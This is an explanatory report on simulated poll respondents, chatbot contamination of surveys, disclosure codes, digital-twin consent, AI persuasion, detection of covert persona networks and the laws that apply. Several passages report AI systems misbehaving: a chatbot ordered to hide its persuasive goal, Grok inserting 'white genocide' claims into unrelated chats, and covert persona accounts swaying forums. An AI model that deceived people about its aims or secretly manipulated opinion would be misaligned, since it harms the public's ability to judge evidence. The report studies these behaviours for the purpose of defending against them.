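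In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested three ways of removing bogus respondents for Pew, using an opt-in survey of 11,114 Americans from November 2024, shortly after the presidential election. The first method used trap questions whose true answer was almost certainly no, such as whether the respondent had visited the International Space Station (10% said yes). The second was a commercial screening service that checked people's devices and their answers to a few preliminary questions. The third kept only people whose names and addresses matched a national file of registered voters.

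| | No screening | Trap questions | Screening service | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average advantage of being listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

Trap questions removed the fewest people and improved the data about as much as the screening service did. Voter-file matching made the data worse because it removed people who refused to give a name and address. They made up about half the sample, and most were genuine. Only 3% of those who refused said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who gave their details. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, who may have been someone else.

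Trump won by about two points, so the last row shows that every method made the estimate of the vote less accurate. The genuine respondents included too many Harris voters, while the bogus ones tended to say they had voted for the winner. These errors had largely cancelled out, so removing bogus respondents exposed the excess of Harris voters.

Mercer classified only 1% of written answers as probably AI-generated, and these were easy to spot. The study therefore mostly measures how well the methods work on careless or dishonest people. Trap questions, such as whether someone has visited the moon, catch respondents who say yes to everything, but Westwood's personas never said yes to that question.

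### Why random sampling gives better protection

Pew Research Center recruits its own panel by selecting home addresses at random and inviting people by post, so nobody can volunteer or open several accounts. A member could still ask a chatbot for answers, but couldn't do it on a large scale. According to Pew's *Q&A*, five bots that each take 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1 a survey would make $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel takes fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, and could earn at most about $22.

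The same barrier makes it much harder to distort a poll for political reasons, because an attacker would have to recruit people Pew had already selected. Random sampling doesn't prevent other errors, such as poor weighting.

### When the human data contain machine answers

Contaminated surveys also make simulated personas harder to evaluate. If a language model wrote some of the supposedly human answers used to judge the personas, they are partly being compared with model output.

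Suppose people's true average support for bus spending is *H*, the personas' average is *F*, and a share *c* of the supposedly human answers come from agents that answer as the personas do. The survey average is then (1 − *c*)*H* + *cF*, and the personas appear to be wrong by

$$F - \left[(1-c)H + cF\right] = (1-c)(F-H)$$

With a true average of 52 and a persona average of 60, the real error is 8 points.

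| Share of machine answers | "Human" average | Apparent error of the personas |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.0 | 8.0 points |
| 1% | 52.1 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 52.8 | 7.2 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 4.8 |

At the 1% that Sehgal's group found on Prolific, the effect is negligible. At 40%, a bad simulation starts to look fairly accurate. Correcting the personas with these interviews would not help, because it would move the estimate to the contaminated average. The result could also look more precise, since personas would probably predict a machine's answers better than a person's.

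Chatbot answers in survey data can also make it harder to notice that personas' answers vary too little. Xu and Malkin found that the written answers they suspected of coming from chatbots were more alike than the others, with an average similarity score of 0.54 compared with 0.35.

Digital twins may be especially vulnerable to survey answers written by chatbots. If someone uses a chatbot to answer both the profile questions and the later test questions, the twin may match those answers very well, even though they aren't the person's own. The surveys used to build twins are long, and Sehgal and colleagues found that chatbot help was more common in longer and better-paid studies.

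Contamination of this kind can't explain the poor results reported so far, because it makes personas look more accurate than they are. In tests by Zhang's group, 8.6% of 105 respondents from Verasight failed. Even if about 6% of Verasight's respondents were agents that answered just like its personas, an observed error of 10 points would mean a true error of about 10.7 points.

Older kinds of fraud can have the opposite effect and make an accurate simulation look wrong, because people who say yes to everything don't answer as a sensible persona would. This is especially a problem for results about young or Hispanic adults, since Pew found that bogus respondents often claim to belong to those groups. Pew's test of digital twins largely avoids the problem because it used high-quality polls.

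If researchers clean the data by removing every answer that reads like a chatbot's, they will also remove some real people who write or think that way, and the personas will look less human than they are. Checks on typing patterns or for automated browsers are safer because they don't depend on the opinions expressed. Election results and sales figures avoid the problem entirely, but they cover only a small part of what pollsters ask about.

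## Safeguards and rules, and whether they work

Machine answers can also reach the public through polls in which every respondent is simulated. In March 2026 Heartland Forward, a think tank in Arkansas, announced that 88% of Americans saw maternal mortality as a serious problem. The startup Aaru had simulated all the respondents, as a note at the end of the document explained. *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) also reported that nearly 60% of these simulated respondents had been through complications in pregnancy or childbirth, or were close to someone who had.

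The claim about complications is the oddest because a persona can imitate an opinion, but it has no real events in its own life or its relatives' lives to report.

In its press release, Heartland Forward described the method as "simulation-based polling". Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say* reports that Axios presented the findings as the views of American adults and later added a note that Aaru is an AI simulation firm. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that in July the same campaign paid for a poll of 1,001 registered voters. The questions were different, so the poll doesn't show how accurate the simulated figures were.

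### Protecting people who read polls

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for US pollsters, changed its rules three months after the Heartland announcement. Under its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), only human beings count as respondents, and researchers should not use "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI. Anyone who mixes human and simulated answers must say so and give the number of human responses. They must also explain how they generated the simulated answers, what instructions they gave any chatbot, and at which steps researchers checked the output.

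The rule about wording may do more good than the rules about disclosure. Heartland Forward disclosed the simulation, but a journalist who reads "poll" and "respondents" on the first page has little reason to check the last page for a correction.

ESOMAR, an international association of market researchers with members in more than 130 countries, sets rules for commercial research in a code it shares with the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025). Researchers must tell clients when they use synthetic personas and how much human oversight there was. When they publish, they must disclose any significant use of AI or synthetic data. The code does not ban calling a study of synthetic personas a poll.

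In *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, Deane (2026) writes, "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys." Pew has tested digital twins but does not use AI to create or model public opinion. It does let researchers use AI to write analysis code and sort written answers into categories. In *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*, NORC, a large survey organisation at the University of Chicago, calls high-quality human data essential to trustworthy research.

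50+1, a website that averages election polls, refuses to include simulated ones. Averaging works because each poll has a measurable sampling error, which comes from questioning a limited number of people, and because pollsters make partly different mistakes. If five firms simulate voters with the same model, they may well share its mistakes, which averaging would not remove.

The codes are weaker on validation. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), from an AAPOR task force, rates simulated responses as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, and especially risky outside clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory work. It proposes four checks: whether the model is doing the intended task, how well it does it, whether the results hold when the prompt or model changes, and whether repeated runs give the same results. A persona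 whose answers shift by ten points when someone reorders its description would fail the third check. But the task force sets no pass marks, and a researcher can satisfy AAPOR's disclosure rule by stating that information about validation is unavailable.

Neither code requires researchers to register their prompts in advance, as Cummins recommends. If researchers publish only the final prompt, readers can't tell how many others they tried. Suppose 20 reasonable prompts give estimates that scatter around 50% support with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest estimate will typically be about 59%, and a client who wants good news could publish it with its prompt and every other required detail.

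Enforcement is also limited. AAPOR can investigate complaints, but organisations choose whether to join its *Transparency Initiative* and promise to follow its disclosure standards. No code stops someone willing to lie. In summer 2026 a firm called Median Strategies released a poll that put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor. Hong narrowly lost, and the 21-year-old behind the firm admitted to inventing the results, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). The best protection against this is for editors to check polls before publishing them. The Associated Press verifies a poll's transparency and methods before reporting it, as PBS's *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* explains.

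### Protecting people who have a twin

Someone who agreed to answer 500 questions has not agreed to answer any others, but the purpose of a digital twin is to predict how they would answer new ones. A twin might predict how a person voted even if that person refused to tell an interviewer.

Courtright's *Code in Action* applies the ethics code of the Insights Association, a US trade body, to simulated respondents. Building these from people's answers may be a material change from the purpose those people agreed to, so researchers should explain such uses in plain language and think carefully before using older data whose consent forms don't mention them. ESOMAR's code requires any new use to fit the original purpose, and researchers must respect people's requests not to reuse their data. The trade magazine Quirk's argues that a one-to-one copy of a person needs more specific consent than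 general modelling does, because participants probably expect statistical analysis rather than an imitation of themselves.

Park's group at Stanford has the best-developed safeguards. Outside researchers can freely use combined results on fixed tasks, but they must pass a review to get individual answers to new questions, according to *Generative Agent Simulations of 1000 People* (2024). IBM's *Meet your AI twin* reports that participants can see logs of how researchers use their twins and can withdraw. Columbia University's ethics board approved both the surveys and the creation of the twins for the mega-study, according to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025).

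If a participant withdraws, researchers can easily delete a twin that is a transcript they paste into a prompt. Removing the person's data is much harder if they have fine-tuned a model on many people's answers, because no separate part of the model holds one person's answers.

Individual consent does not settle whether an institution should consult a simulation at all. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that officials may prefer simulated publics because real ones are slower, more expensive and more likely to object. If a council simulates residents' views on a new road instead of asking them, the residents have had no say, even if everyone simulated had consented.

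### Labels and warnings

The simplest protection against persuasive AI is to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labels made no significant difference to how persuasive messages were. In the study, 1,601 Americans read AI-written policy messages, which moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Some participants were told that the author was an AI model and others that it was a human expert, and 94.6% of them believed the label.

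*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label in live conversations between 1,500 British adults and a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. Their opinions shifted by 6.3 points.

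The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98–99% knew this, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. The experiment is so weak a test of labels on covert personas because their readers may not know that an AI is writing. A label on such a persona might mainly affect whether people reply, as it did with the awards on Reddit.

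In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand tested a short general warning that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The reductions look smaller in absolute terms, at 1.8 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, where the result for the general warning narrowly missed statistical significance. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot would argue for gave no detectable extra protection.

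| What people read first | What the AI argued for | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | A British policy | None detected |
| AI label, aim and instructions | A British policy | About half |
| Warning that AI can be prompted to persuade | Usually the side opposed to the person's own | 48% |
| Claim that ChatGPT is biased against the person's party | The consensus among economists | 28% |

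The last row, from *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), shows the main drawback of warnings. The study's chatbot was instructed to stay truthful while correcting misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Among 2,144 Americans, 34.4% of those who saw no warning abandoned their misconception, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning, which included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other party. A politician who dislikes what an accurate chatbot tells voters could use the same tactic.

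Whether a general warning does more good than harm depends on how often chatbots mislead people. Suppose nine in ten persuasive conversations move people 10 points towards the truth, and one in ten moves them 10 points away from it. The average gain is 8 points, and a warning that halved every effect would reduce it to 4. The same warning would help if most conversations were misleading. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI generally, but they did not test whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

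These results also seem to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made little difference. Conspiracy theories depend more on checkable facts than most political opinions do, which could explain the difference, but DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning also worked against factual corrections. Perhaps the effect depends on whether the notice gives people a reason to distrust the evidence. They get such a reason when told that the AI is biased or was ordered to hide its goal, but not when told only that it will argue with them. If so, campaigns forced to disclose their aims would word the notice as blandly as they could, and it might protect people less than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's version did.

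All these notices appeared just before the conversation, and the researchers measured opinions right after it. People may stop noticing a warning they see every day. Some participants may also have reported less change because they did not want to seem gullible.

### Protecting online communities from fake accounts

Labels and warnings don't help much if an operator hides the use of AI, so platforms also have to look for the accounts. Even if every persona writes differently, platforms may be able to detect the network because its accounts appear in the same places.

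Suppose a forum has 1,000 discussions a week and 10,000 members who each join 20 of them at random. Two unrelated members would share 0.4 discussions on average. Even with about 50 million possible pairs, there is only about a 3% chance that at least one pair would share eight or more, so such a pair would be worth investigating. But real people don't choose discussions at random. Supporters of one football club or parents at one school will constantly join the same ones, and a platform that banned every such pair would lose many genuine members.

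An operator can avoid this kind of detection by keeping its personas apart, but then they can't support one another in the same discussion, which is a large part of how a swarm would create synthetic consensus. The risk of detection can therefore make a network less useful even if the network is never found. Platforms do catch some covert personas, as Reddit apparently did in the Zurich experiment, although nobody has published how.

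Another approach is to have people prove that they are human. In the most private designs, an issuer such as a government office checks a person once and gives them a digital credential. Cryptography then lets the person show a website that they hold a valid credential and have not already used it to open an account there. The website can't learn who the person is, and websites can't link the person's accounts to each other.

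Credentials would limit how many accounts one operator can open, but they wouldn't show who writes the posts. People already trade survey accounts, and some would rent out their credentials. If renting one cost $20, 1,000 personas would cost $20,000, and the operator would also have to find 1,000 willing people. That would deter a small marketing firm more than a government.

Even a private credential system weakens anonymity, because people have to trust the issuer, which a dissident may have good reason not to do. People without official papers could also lose access. Requiring a name or passport would be much worse, because many people discuss abuse, illness or their employer only where nobody can identify them. A forum could reduce the harm by making the credential optional and showing which accounts have one.

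### Outside audits of chatbots

A hidden bias in a popular chatbot could sway the public without any fake accounts. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. Users noticed quickly. Detecting a subtler change might require an outside auditor, who would send the chatbot many test conversations and compare its answers with those of other models or earlier versions.

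In Velez's experiment, the biased chatbot mentioned universal basic income in 3.4% of conversations. An auditor who sampled similar conversations at random would need about 87 to have a 95% chance of seeing one mention, and many more to establish a bias. If the auditor already suspected the subject, asking directly about jobs and taxes would be quicker.

That chatbot also argued against each user's view, so an auditor who averaged over all users could see arguments on both sides and conclude that it was balanced. To detect this, the auditor would have to pose as users with different opinions and compare the replies. Simulated personas would suit this task well, because it only requires them to state a view consistently.

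### What the law covers

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required providers of systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. A separate duty covers AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* explains that this duty applies only where the text has had no human review or editorial control. The rules also apply to foreign companies whose output is used in the EU, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

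The AI Act has also banned manipulative AI since February 2025, but the ban is narrow. It applies only to systems whose subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban would probably not cover a persona that shifts opinions on rent control by a few points.

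The EU's regulation on political advertising requires advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsor. If the sponsor used personal data to target the advertisement, a notice must also explain the main targeting criteria. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the regulation does not cover chatbots and suggest it as a model for rules that would. A message that a party pays for could still count as an advertisement if a persona delivers it.

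California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, prohibits deceiving people about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Operators can comply by disclosing that it is a bot. Utah passed a disclosure law in 2024 and Maine did in 2025, but both laws mainly cover commerce.

| Rule | Published simulated poll | Private test audience | Covert persona |
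|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, telling people they are talking to an AI | No | No | Yes |
| AI Act, labelling text on public matters | Only without human review or editorial control | No | Only without human review or editorial control |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Unlikely | No | Only if significant harm is likely |
| EU political advertising | Unlikely | No | If it speaks for a political sponsor |
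| California's bot law | No | No | If it seeks a sale or a vote |

Courts may interpret these texts differently. The European Commission published guidelines on Article 50 in July 2026, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively, as DLA Piper (2026) notes.

The rules leave large gaps. A think tank could publish a simulated poll in Europe without a label if an editor had reviewed the text. None of these rules stops a campaign from testing messages on personas in private, although European data-protection law would apply if the personas were twins of identifiable people. California's law probably would not have covered the Zurich accounts, because they were not used to seek sales or votes.

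### What AI companies allow

AI companies can act where the law doesn't, since they can ban a customer without proving a crime. Their rules on political use differ. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibits political campaigning and lobbying as well as election interference, so even an honest party can't run a labelled chatbot to explain its programme. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban but announced in August 2025 that it would narrow it to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. This approach requires the company to judge which campaigns are deceptive, often from a few requests.

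The companies also disagree about whether persuasion belongs in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Operators can evade usage rules by switching to a model they run themselves. A safety framework could catch a dangerous ability before release, but the test would have to measure something other than the ability to argue well, because useful models need that too.

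### The burden on honest users

Critics object that such rules mostly burden people who obey them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment supports this objection. The campaign that disclosed its aims lost half its effect, and participants found its methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. A campaign that hid everything would have kept its 12.6-point effect and avoided the harsher judgment, unless someone found out. Disclosure also depends on what the operator chooses to reveal, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such notices to be binding and open to audit.

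This is a good argument against relying on disclosure to stop foreign intelligence services. It is much weaker for simulated polls, where the people involved usually publish under their own names and want to be believed. Heartland Forward did not hide the simulation, so a clear rule about the word "poll" might have prevented the confusion. Rules can also be useful against people who ignore them, because they give a platform or prosecutor grounds to act without having to show that anyone was persuaded.

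Researchers have a similar complaint, since many persuasion experiments would be impossible if participants had to read the chatbot's instructions first. The AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but this exemption may not cover an experiment on the public. Ethics boards can let researchers reveal the instructions afterwards instead.

The effect on ordinary speech is harder to limit. Someone who writes poorly in a second language may use a chatbot to polish an anonymous post about their employer, and a rule that treated all AI-assisted text alike would label that post the same way as propaganda. Lawmakers could avoid much of this by targeting paid campaigns and operators who run many accounts, as the rules on political advertising partly do. But such rules would miss the lone operator with a single convincing persona, who is also the hardest to catch.
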